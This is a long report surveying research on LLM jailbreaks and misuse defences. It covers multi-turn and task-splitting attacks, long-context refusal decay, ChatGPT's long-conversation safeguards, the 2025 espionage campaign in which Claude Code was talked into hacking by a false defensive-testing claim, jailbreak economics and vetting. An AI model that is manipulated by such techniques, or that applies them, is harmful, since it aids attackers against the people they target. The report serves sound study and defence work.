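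The third finding, reported in *M2S* (2025), is that human attackers who used several messages succeeded on over 70% of the requests in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Automated single-message attacks had succeeded less than 10% of the time against strong defences. A defence can therefore pass automated single-message tests and still fail against people. The human attackers had both human judgement and more messages, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the failure came from the length of the conversation.

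The inventors of later attacks often reported even higher success rates, partly because they chose their own test conditions. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. They first ran each attack roughly as its inventors had, with up to 50 messages to the target and the attack's own automated judge. Then they limited every attack to ten messages and counted a success only if three judges agreed.

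| Attack | GPT-5, original rules | GPT-5, equal rules | GPT-4o, equal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 11.3% | 44.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 7.6% | 17.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 25.2% | 59.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 10.7% | 19.5% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 18.3% | 67.3% |

Chain of Attack ranked first against GPT-5 under its own rules but third when every attack followed the same rules, while Crescendo rose from last to second. Stricter judging caused most of the drop in success rates for Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door. Every attack was much less successful against GPT-5 than against the older GPT-4o, so at least one developer's newer model resisted gradual persuasion better. The best attack still succeeded against GPT-5 on a quarter of the requests.

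### One message or many?

A fair comparison of short and long attacks needs an agreed definition of an attempt. If a ten-message conversation counts as one attempt, the attacker gets ten chances to receive a harmful answer in that attempt. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an attack called GOAT on five models under two ways of counting. On average, GOAT succeeded on 17.6% of HarmBench requests when only the last answer in each conversation counted, and on 63.0% when a harmful answer to any of the first ten messages counted.

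The same paper has some of the few published results on current models. The table shows results from one attempt at each HarmBench request, and only the last answer counts. A dash means the paper reports no figure.

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with a fixed disguise | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| One message, written by a model trained to attack | 3.1% | 1.3% | – |
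| Crescendo | 9.4% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| SEMA-Auto, trained on a small open-weight model | 7.5% | 2.5% | – |
| SEMA-Auto, trained on the target itself | 53.5% | 66.0% | 38.4% |

The second and fourth rows are the most comparable, because in both a trained model writes the attack without having practised on the target. The multi-turn attacker succeeded about twice as often per attempt, but each of its attempts could run to ten messages. If attempts were independent, ten separate tries with the one-message attack would succeed on about 27% of requests to GPT-5.4 and 12% to Haiku 4.5. That assumption probably makes these figures too high. Even so, an attacker with ten messages might do as well by starting afresh each time as by holding one conversation.

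Training the attacker against the target model mattered far more than the number of messages, raising SEMA-Auto's success rate against GPT-5.4 from 7.5% to 53.5%. No single-message attacker in the paper was trained this way, so the last row can't show how much the conversation itself added. This method also requires repeatedly sending a developer's model several harmful conversations for each of 416 training requests, which might get an ordinary account banned.

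The 38.4% for GPT-6 Astra isn't directly comparable with Gray Swan's rates of a few per cent for weapons requests, because HarmBench covers many subjects that developers protect less heavily. The automated judges may also have counted some fairly harmless answers as successes. In the one successful conversation with Astra that Feng and colleagues print, Astra gave a bulleted outline of an overview it had described as non-operational, and all three judges counted this as a success. With ten attempts per request, SEMA-Auto's success rate against Astra was 74.2% according to one judge and 56.0% according to another. Against Haiku 4.5, the rates from the same two judges were 95.6% and 58.5%.

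Other experiments suggest that conversations help attackers most against better-defended models. He et al. tried one-message and multi-turn attacks on three open-weight models, with up to five messages per attempt. The best one-message attack succeeded on about 71% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B, more than any multi-turn attack that had not been specially trained. Against gpt-oss-20b, no one-message attack averaged more than about 4%, while two of the untrained multi-turn attacks reached 35%.

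Sending several messages gave little advantage in *David vs. Goliath* (2026), in which one AI learned to talk another into misusing its tools. On the hardest tasks, the attacker's success rate peaked at 77.4% when it could send up to three messages, and at 73.1% when it could send only one but had more room to write. In both cases it settled on prompts of about 70 tokens, so it made little use of the extra messages or the extra space.

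In an experiment with human-written attacks, the earlier messages in a conversation greatly helped one kind of attack, but most other kinds gained nothing from them. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) collected 4,371 attempts from a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into sending money to the wrong recipient. Uchibeke replayed them on 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, once with only the attacker's last message and once with the whole conversation. At one security level, the full conversations produced 113 forbidden payments, 111 of them from a single group of attempts that used forged receipts.

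An attacker replaying a fixed script can't respond to what the new model writes, so a live conversation could work better. Payments are also a narrow test. But the design keeps the number of attempts equal and measures success directly from the bank's records, so no judge has to decide whether an attack succeeded. If longer conversations generally weakened safeguards, the effect should have appeared in more than one kind of attack.

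Successful attacks also tend to be short. *PsychoPass* (2026) ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four open-weight models. The successful ones took 3.3 messages on average, while the failures all ran to the limit of eight because the software stopped only when an attack succeeded or it ran out of messages. SEMA-Auto's successful attacks took a median of two messages. A detector trained on data like these could learn to treat long conversations as safe, because the attacks that worked had already stopped.

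### Length without an attacker

An attack that succeeds after three messages is little evidence of what happens after 300. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of length alone in *When Refusals Fail* by giving AI agents harmful tasks surrounded by up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a public test in which agents have simulated tools such as web search. In different runs the padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles or descriptions of other tasks, and none of it was meant to persuade the model of anything.

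The effects differed by model. With random padding after the task, the small model GPT-4.1-nano went from refusing about 5% of harmful tasks to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused far less often at full length, though the final rate is given as about 10% in the paper's summary and as half the starting rate in its main text. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1's changed little until the text approached its maximum length, then jumped.

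A fall in refusals did not necessarily make a model more dangerous, because the padding also made some models much worse at ordinary tasks. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks dropped to zero at 200,000 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of its extra refusals had nothing to do with safety training. A model that stayed capable at great length but stopped refusing would be worrying, and none of the four clearly behaved that way. All four are now old, and newer models that handle long texts better could remain capable of carrying out harmful tasks when their refusals fall.

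The study also found a few cases where the agent refused after it had started work. By then it may already have searched for information or used a tool, so a refusal rate can overstate how much harm the refusals prevented.

### Long conversations with ordinary users

OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations even when users aren't attacking them. *Helping people when they need it most*, which OpenAI published in August 2025 after what it called heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, says that the safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention their intent but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

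Failing to protect a user in distress during a long conversation is a different problem from jailbreaking, even if the same weakness in a model contributes to both. Someone in distress usually isn't hiding anything, and may have stated the danger plainly an hour earlier. The safeguard fails because the model gives that message too little weight, or gradually starts agreeing with the user as the conversation goes on. An attacker chooses messages that hide the danger, and can start again whenever the model starts responding cautiously. Remembering earlier messages should therefore help the distressed user much more than it hinders the attacker. Bans can stop an attacker, but would be a poor way to treat someone in a crisis.

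OpenAI made several changes over the following nine months. In September 2025, it announced that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). In October, it updated ChatGPT's default model and built a test from realistic long conversations in which a model was likely to fail. OpenAI estimates that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025).

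In May 2026, OpenAI added memory that reaches beyond a single chat. A model trained for the purpose writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, when a conversation contains signs of serious danger. ChatGPT can then take them into account in a later conversation that would otherwise look harmless. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports these gains in safe responses on deliberately difficult tests:

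| Setting | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI gives no starting rates, but the percentage increases limit what some of them could have been. A safe-response rate can't exceed 100%, so a rate that rose by half must have started at two thirds or less. The earlier system therefore failed at least a third of the time on the May test of long conversations about self-harm, seven months after OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability. The two tests probably contained different conversations, and both overrepresent hard cases, so neither shows how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. They do show that a reliability figure for long conversations depends heavily on which conversations the developer picks.

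The notes' drawbacks appear modest so far. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with the notes and those written without them. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. A wrong note about a person's state of mind could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious in a later conversation, and the person might not know why. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

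The system covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI wrote in May that it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where deliberate attackers are a bigger concern. It does not appear to have announced any since.

### Training and classifiers that use the whole conversation

A developer can train a model on conversations that gradually turn harmful. He et al. did this with Qwen2.5-7B. They took successful attacks and rewrote the model's answers at the final, openly harmful step and at earlier steps that had helped the attack.

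| Attack | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 47.2% | 15.7% |
| MUSE-A | 51.6% | 1.9% |
| He and colleagues' own attack | 87.8% | 9.4% |

After training, the small model did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, and its score on school mathematics fell from 86.5% to 84.5%. Most of the protection came from the final training step, which taught the model to refuse once a conversation reached a harmful request. A version trained without the earlier steps, which taught it to recognise where a conversation was heading, let through an average of 9.6% across the three attacks, compared with 9.0% for the full version.

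These results would be more convincing if the attacker had practised on the repaired model. That kind of practice turned SEMA-Auto from a minor threat to GPT-5.4 into a serious one. The training can also have side effects. SafeMT, another defence in the same comparison, sharply reduced the success of all three multi-turn attacks, but the success rate of one set of single-message attacks rose from 36.4% to 41.8%.

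A classifier can use the conversation history without any change to the model. Cunningham and colleagues found that Anthropic's exchange classifier often caught requests that attackers had split into fragments, because the model had to reassemble the fragments to answer.

That success depends on the fragments being combined where the classifier can detect them. If the attacker assembles the answers on their own computer, the model never writes the complete harmful content.

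### Watching an agent at work

A long agent task leaves a fuller record because the agent has to take actions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that an agent working through a harmful task in pieces typically takes smaller harmful actions, such as obtaining passwords, several steps before completing it. A monitor can flag these actions even if the user's instructions look innocent.

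The benchmark also sets a rule for timing. If *E* is the first point at which the record shows harm and *O* is the point at which the agent carries out the harmful act, a flag at time *t* counts only if

*E* ≤ *t* ≤ *O*

A flag after *O* comes too late to prevent anything. A flag before *E* doesn't count, because otherwise a monitor could get a perfect score by flagging every task at the first step, which in real use would stop a lot of legitimate work.

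It can also be harder to jailbreak a model for a long task than for a single answer, as the UK AI Security Institute's experts found with Claude Fable 5. If an agent stops at step 12 of 30, the attacker's task is unfinished even though the agent completed the first 11 steps.

Another option is to restrict what the agent can do, however persuasive the conversation. In Uchibeke's experiment, a simple program checked each payment against a list of permitted recipients before the money moved. At the three levels where some recipients were allowed and others forbidden, the models alone made forbidden payments in 140 of 76,842 trials. With the check, they made none in 69,297 trials, and more than 25,000 permitted payments still went through. Uchibeke's company develops this kind of check, but the logic is sound because the program doesn't use the conversation as input, so persuasion can't affect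 it. The method works only where someone can list the allowed actions in advance, and no such list exists for answers to chemistry questions.

### What task splitting leaves uncaught

Task splitting takes less skill than it might seem, because a model can do it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) used GPT-4o to split 253 harmful agent tasks into an average of six pieces each, then used three classifiers to check that each piece looked harmless on its own. The researchers had designed the tasks to be easy to split, however, so the exercise doesn't show how many real criminal projects could be split as easily.

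The obvious defence against an attack split across several requests is to remember earlier requests and check whether they combine into something harmful. *TwinGate* (2026) describes a system that does this across all of a service's traffic, without knowing who sent each request. It reports much better results than filters that check each request alone, which miss split-up attacks and block complicated but legitimate work.

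A system like this has to decide which requests belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, show why that may be impossible. Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of a harmful task. A single attacker might control all three and combine the answers, or the accounts might belong to three strangers with ordinary reasons for asking. If the accounts, wording and timing are identical in both cases, the developer receives exactly the same information. Any rule, even one that uses a better classifier, must then treat both cases the same way, so it either lets the attacker through or blocks the strangers.

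A developer can use account age to help detect an attacker who keeps opening new accounts if the innocent users who request these pieces have long-standing ones. When innocent requests also come from new accounts, the developer can block more attacks only by blocking more harmless requests at the same rate.

A rough calculation shows how bad that trade-off is. Suppose a task needs four pieces and the developer is willing to refuse 1% of innocent requests for each. The attacker's requests face the same 1% risk, so all four get through 96% of the time (0.99⁴). To cut that to 50%, the developer would have to refuse about 16% of innocent requests. If the attacker can retry each refused request once from another account, with the same independent risk, the whole task gets through about 90% of the time even at the 16% refusal rate.

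Sun and colleagues tested the theory on 91 tasks that models refuse when asked directly. They collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work. A defence could refuse at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten defences they tried stopped the attacks within those limits. On kinds of task new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time within two. In another experiment, an attacker who adapted based on which requests got through succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who never changed approach.

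The researchers conclude that developers need information or control from outside the requests. Developers could link accounts more reliably, make new ones costly to open, or restrict what people can do with the answers. The first two measures, identity checks and account costs, also limit repeated attempts, and in both cases they reduce privacy and access.

The result covers only tasks that an attacker can divide entirely into pieces that innocent people also request. A dangerous project may contain a step that few people have a legitimate reason to ask about, and a developer can block that step wherever it appears. Splitting is therefore likely to work best in fields such as cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same code, and less well for the rarest steps in making a biological weapon. The attacker also needs a second model, or enough knowledge, to divide the task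 and combine the answers.

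## Whether making jailbreaks expensive prevents misuse

A developer can accept that some attackers will break its safeguards and still argue that the safeguards prevent most misuse. Anthropic made this argument in June 2026, when it defended its strategy of making jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive and using monitoring to catch the attacks that succeed. *Redeploying Fable 5* compares jailbreaks to the security flaws that all ordinary software has, but adds that software flaws are generally easier to find and fix.

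### The price an attacker actually pays

Suppose that finding a new jailbreak costs *C*, obtaining and using someone else's costs *R*, and getting equally useful help from another source costs *O*. An attacker who knows these prices will choose the cheapest option, so the safeguards deter someone with a budget of *B* only if

min(*C*, *R*, *O*) > *B*

Suppose finding a new jailbreak costs $50,000, reusing someone else's costs $500, and getting the same help from another model costs $100. The attacker would use the other model, even if the developer raised the cost of finding a new jailbreak to $500,000.

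The argument that expensive jailbreaks prevent misuse assumes that dangerous attackers have limited means, that each has to pay for their own jailbreak, and that no equally useful alternative is cheaper. It also assumes that the developer fixes a jailbreak before whoever found it does serious harm. Fast fixes can partly protect against well-funded attackers and shared jailbreaks, because the developer can cut off both, but not against attackers who switch to another company's cheaper model.

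### Attackers with and without money

The assumption that attackers have limited means is most plausible for people who act alone. Someone planning a bombing may have a few thousand dollars, no experience of jailbreaking and nobody to ask for help. If finding a jailbreak takes a specialist a week, this person probably won't manage it. Safeguards that stop only such people are still worth having, because there are far more violent individuals than hostile governments, and a government can hire experts instead of asking a chatbot.

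Known misuse involves a much wider range of attackers. Timm and colleagues cite lone actors who used models to plan shootings and bombings, terrorist groups that used them in combat and daily operations, and states that used them for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more state-linked cases among the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, according to Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026), an Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target US naval forces.

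FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that five of the case studies involve biological research that could have aided weapons development. Most earlier examples of biological misuse came from research settings. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored biological activity, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

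Attackers can also avoid paying for queries by stealing access to a model. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent built to hijack other people's unprotected models and use them to steal passwords and generate cryptocurrency. The price of queries is therefore a poor deterrent, though the skill needed to jailbreak a model is much harder to steal.

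Defenders of the argument can reply that even a rich attacker has reason to avoid a difficult target. The attackers in Anthropic's September report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except in one case of illicit distillation, which means trying to copy a model by training another on its answers. That was the only case involving Fable or Mythos models. This fits the idea that strong safeguards send attackers elsewhere, but the evidence is weak, because Fable 5 was available for only about two months of the period the report covers and Anthropic selected the most notable cases it had detected.

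### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a well-resourced attacker. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

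The group's software divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own, gave them to separate copies of Claude, and combined the results. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and, at its peak, performed several operations per second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing to exploit it, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

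Getting past Claude's refusals seems to have been one of the easier parts of the attack. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and persuaded Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. They relied mostly on free security tools and put their effort into connecting these tools to Claude. The group was clearly skilled at organising an attack, but since a simple lie was enough to jailbreak the model in 2025, the case can't show whether making jailbreaks much harder would have stopped a state.

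Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers down. It sometimes reported stolen passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

The campaign's persistence made it dangerous, but the sustained activity also eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company closed accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. By then the group had already broken into some of them. Other targets may have escaped because of the bans, Claude's errors or their own security, and Anthropic's description doesn't separate these causes.

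### What banned accounts can show

One campaign could be unusual, but *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers gave each attacker a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential damage.

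Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The espionage group got the maximum score of 100 with 30 recognised attack techniques, fewer than some low-risk attackers used. Unlike those attackers, it had software that chained the techniques together with little human involvement.

The share of attackers with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may explain some of the increase. But they also found more attackers of low or moderate skill using Claude inside networks they had already entered, which had previously been a mark of the most dangerous group. If AI can replace this much hacking skill, getting past the safeguards becomes a larger part of the remaining work, so making jailbreaks harder helps defenders more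 than it did when attackers also had to be good hackers.

The sample includes only people who got caught. If the most skilled attackers avoid detection, the weak relationship between skill and risk may hold only among those who don't. The sample is also a subset of the accounts Anthropic banned, chosen because investigators knew enough about them to classify their methods. And the figures count malicious activity, not jailbreaks, so they don't show how many attackers had to work to get past a safeguard and how many simply asked.

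The number of bans also doesn't show how many attackers there were. If the 832 accounts were all that Anthropic caught, the total would have been 1,040 at a detection rate of 80%, or 10,400 at 8%.

A company could narrow this range with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose automated tools flag 500 malicious accounts, investigators working independently find 300, and 150 accounts are on both lists. The tools caught half the accounts the investigators found, so they probably caught about half of all malicious accounts, which puts the total at around 1,000. The two methods together found 650, leaving about 350 undetected. The number undetected would be higher if careful attackers tend to evade both methods.

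Anthropic can observe only the use of Claude, so no calculation of this kind can include people who used another company's model. When Anthropic bans an attacker, it may record the campaign as over even though the attacker continued it elsewhere.

### One discovery, many users

Once someone has found a jailbreak, later users can skip the research and need only access to the result. The UK AI Security Institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. If 100 people used it, that would average less than four minutes of research per person, plus the time each takes to enter a request.

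Sharing a jailbreak raises the risk of detection, because every use can alert the developer. If each use has a 5% chance of doing so, a jailbreak has less than a 1% chance of going undetected through 100 uses. Someone who wants a jailbreak to last therefore has good reason to keep it within a small group. Developers also fix public jailbreaks, which may be why all 30 that an Anthropic partner tried on Fable 5 failed on single harmful requests.

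Making jailbreaks expensive works better against a public forum than against a terrorist cell, which may need only a small group of people. It also depends on the developer fixing vulnerabilities.

Attackers can also do much of their research where the target's developer can't observe it. A guest on the podcast behind CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* says some jailbreaks his team found on small open-weight models then worked directly on frontier systems.

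Developers don't appear to publish how long jailbreaks keep working after someone shares them, so the evidence comes from individual cases. Some public jailbreaks stop working quickly, but others work even on newer models than the one they were made for, as FAR.AI found when it tested a new Chinese model in May 2026.

### The DeepSeek-V4-Pro test

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tried to get DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every harmful request when they asked directly. They then tried three kinds of attack.

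| Attack | Attacker's time | Success rate | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2, unchanged | About 15 minutes | 100% | The user's message |
| A false claim of special authority | About 45 minutes | 99.6% | The message and the standing instructions to the model |
| Text inserted at the start of the model's answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% | Both of these and the start of the answer |

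Success rates ranged from 98% to 100% in every domain. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so there was almost no jailbreak tax. Struppek and colleagues describe these as attacks for people with little skill. That clearly fits the public jailbreak, which someone had shared on social media. The other two times come from professional red teamers, so a beginner could take longer.

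The public jailbreak is the most worrying result, because DeepSeek had released a new model without fixing a known weakness in the old one. Struppek and colleagues stress that nobody can repair copies of an open-weight model after people download them. The jailbreak will therefore keep working on those copies. But they ran the test through DeepSeek's own API, where the company could have added a classifier or blocked the published prompt, so open weights don't explain why the jailbreak worked there.

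Anyone who runs a model on their own computers may not need a jailbreak, since they can remove its refusals and, as the UK AI Security Institute notes, switch off any separate monitoring. The Institute's experts broke open-weight models about as quickly as they broke the less well-defended hosted models.

### Whether the cheaper model is good enough

An easier alternative to jailbreaking undermines the case for making jailbreaks expensive only if it helps the attacker as much. Open-weight models are still behind the best closed ones. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute's joint evaluation with the US government found that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model,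 also trailed the leading US models.

The size of the gap depends on the task. The Institute earlier estimated it at four months on a general set of benchmarks and up to eight months on long tasks. The Institute suggests that developers may have optimised open models for the popular benchmarks, or that these models are weaker at long tasks. Someone who wants an agent to carry out a complex cyberattack therefore loses more by switching to an open model than someone who wants a question answered.

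Many harmful projects don't need the newest abilities. Novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues already did far better on virology questions with models from mid-2025 than with the web alone. Once an unprotected model is good enough for a harmful task, stronger safeguards on better models do little to prevent it.

An attacker can also try another company's frontier model. Timm and colleagues warn that people refused by one model could "shop around", and their cost estimates varied widely between providers. A test in November 2026 suggests that the problem persists. Researchers evaded the restrictions on four chatbots and got information that could help someone plan violence or attacks on economic institutions, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *American AI Models Could Be Turned Against U.S* (2026).

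Developers of the best-defended models can reply that a competitor's weak safeguards don't justify having weak ones themselves. If every company waited for the others, no model would have good safeguards. Switching models also takes an attacker some time, and the other model may give worse answers. These are good reasons for each company to protect its own model, but they don't show that one company's safeguards prevent much misuse overall.

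### Buying time

The UK AI Security Institute accepts that dangerous abilities will eventually spread to poorly protected models. It argues that strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems can still create an "adaptation buffer", the period between when defenders know about or anticipate a dangerous ability and when malicious people can readily use it. During this period, governments can pass rules and defenders can prepare.

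If open models remain six months behind, safeguards on the leading models restrict access only to abilities that appeared in the past six months, because people can get older ones from open models. Safeguards therefore only delay access to new abilities, and developers have to renew that delay with every generation of models.

Whether a six-month delay is useful depends on what defenders have to do. Software companies can use the same models to find and repair flaws in that time. Preparing for a new biological threat may require vaccines, laboratory capacity and better screening of DNA orders, which can take years. The case for delaying attackers is therefore stronger in cybersecurity, although many organisations are slow to install repairs even when they are available.

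The buffer also ends when the first poorly protected model, open-weight or not, gains the dangerous ability. If two companies release equally capable models in the same month and one has weak safeguards, the other's strong safeguards add almost no time to the buffer. Its length therefore depends on decisions across the industry and in government. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could all contribute to an attack.

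Developers of open models might lengthen the buffer by removing dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that this worked well on open-weight protein models, which are specialised biological tools, and left other abilities largely intact. But the protection did not necessarily survive further training. An attacker with suitable data and some expertise might restore what the developer left out, though this would take more work than removing a model's refusals.

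### Reporting and repairing jailbreaks

Fixing a jailbreak starts with someone telling the developer about it. In ordinary software security, a researcher usually reports a flaw privately, gives the company time to fix it, and then publishes. The UK AI Security Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have explored how far this practice can work for AI safeguards.

Anthropic opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, the company promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

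FAR.AI offers an unredacted version of its leaderboard study to governments, safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers who request it. When a flaw can't be fixed, FAR.AI tells the wider community so that businesses and policymakers can plan around it. The warning helps defenders who would otherwise trust the model, but attackers can also use it to decide which model to choose.

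Developers have published very few repair times. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within 18 days of the order that took Fable 5 offline. The public could use the bypass for only about three days before the model went offline, but very few repairs will involve withdrawing the whole product. In the espionage case, Anthropic's ten days of investigation and bans began when it detected the campaign. For preventing harm, the relevant period starts with the attackers' first success, but Anthropic has not published that date.

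The benefits of fast repair and expensive jailbreaks reinforce each other. Suppose an attacker needs *T* days to find a jailbreak, the developer closes it *D* days after its first use, and the attacker then starts looking for another. Over a long period, the attacker has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

*D* / (*T* + *D*)

If finding a jailbreak takes one working day and closing it takes ten, the attacker has a working jailbreak about 91% of the time. If finding one takes six days and closing it takes two, the share falls to 25%. An attacker could raise these shares by looking for the next jailbreak before losing the current one.

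### Why a repair can leave similar jailbreaks open

The formula treats *T* as fixed, but the second jailbreak may be much easier to find than the first. Blocking one prompt may fail to stop others that use the same idea. If the developer blocks one combination of techniques, an attacker with a toolkit like FAR.AI's has many others to try.

A repair can also be limited to one subject. In the leaderboard study, the expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model had a similar number or more. SpaceXAI had apparently improved its biological safeguards without making the model harder to jailbreak in other domains.

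Developers can use each reported jailbreak to defend against similar ones. Timm and colleagues recommend turning every jailbreak into a reusable template and testing it in many combinations with other techniques. A classifier trained on the successful combinations is more likely to recognise a new variation than a filter trained on a single prompt.

Safeguards do seem to get stronger when a company keeps repairing them. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced multilayered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. Even so, the UK AI Security Institute found new universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, which suggests that repeated repairs make jailbreaks harder to find but not rare.

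### Who pays for stricter safeguards

A strict safeguard disrupts legitimate users every time it blocks their work, while an attacker has to put in the effort to find a jailbreak only once. Anthropic acknowledges that many users have complained that Fable 5's safeguards are too broad. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often make the same requests, so the safeguards mainly disrupt security staff and programmers whose ordinary work resembles security work. In biology, they disrupt researchers who study dangerous organisms to treat or prevent disease.

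Blocking requests that defenders also make is easiest to justify when the model can do something dangerous that no cheaper model can. If an open-weight model gives attackers the same help, blocking the request on Fable 5 inconveniences defenders and prevents little harm. So developers have a reason to relax some restrictions as other models catch up, even if the requests are still alarming.

Vetted access programmes aim to separate legitimate users from malicious ones by checking who they are. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to trusted partners through Project Glasswing, and its Cyber Verification Program lets defenders continue work that would otherwise look suspicious. OpenAI's programmes for cyber defenders and life scientists serve the same purpose. A company that exempts verified professionals can be stricter with everyone else with less disruption to legitimate work.

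Vetting also addresses the lie that worked in the espionage campaign. The attackers only had to tell Claude that they worked for security firms, and the model had no way to check. A company can check employment or professional credentials outside the conversation, so a persuasive story would no longer be enough to gain access. The attackers would have to forge an identity, recruit an insider or steal a verified account.

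But many people with good reasons for asking will not qualify. A student may have no employer to confirm their work, an independent researcher may have no institution, and a small hospital may not know the programme exists. Access can also depend on nationality. When the US government first allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 in June 2026, only some American organisations got it back, and the company was still negotiating access for foreign partners. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many wrongful refusals its programme prevents or how many applicants it turns away.

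A verified account is also more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one because it has fewer restrictions. Companies still need to monitor these accounts, and can do so more precisely if they know what work each user is permitted to do. If a hospital's security team suddenly starts scanning a foreign bank's systems, the company should call the hospital, even if every request falls within the kind of work it approved.
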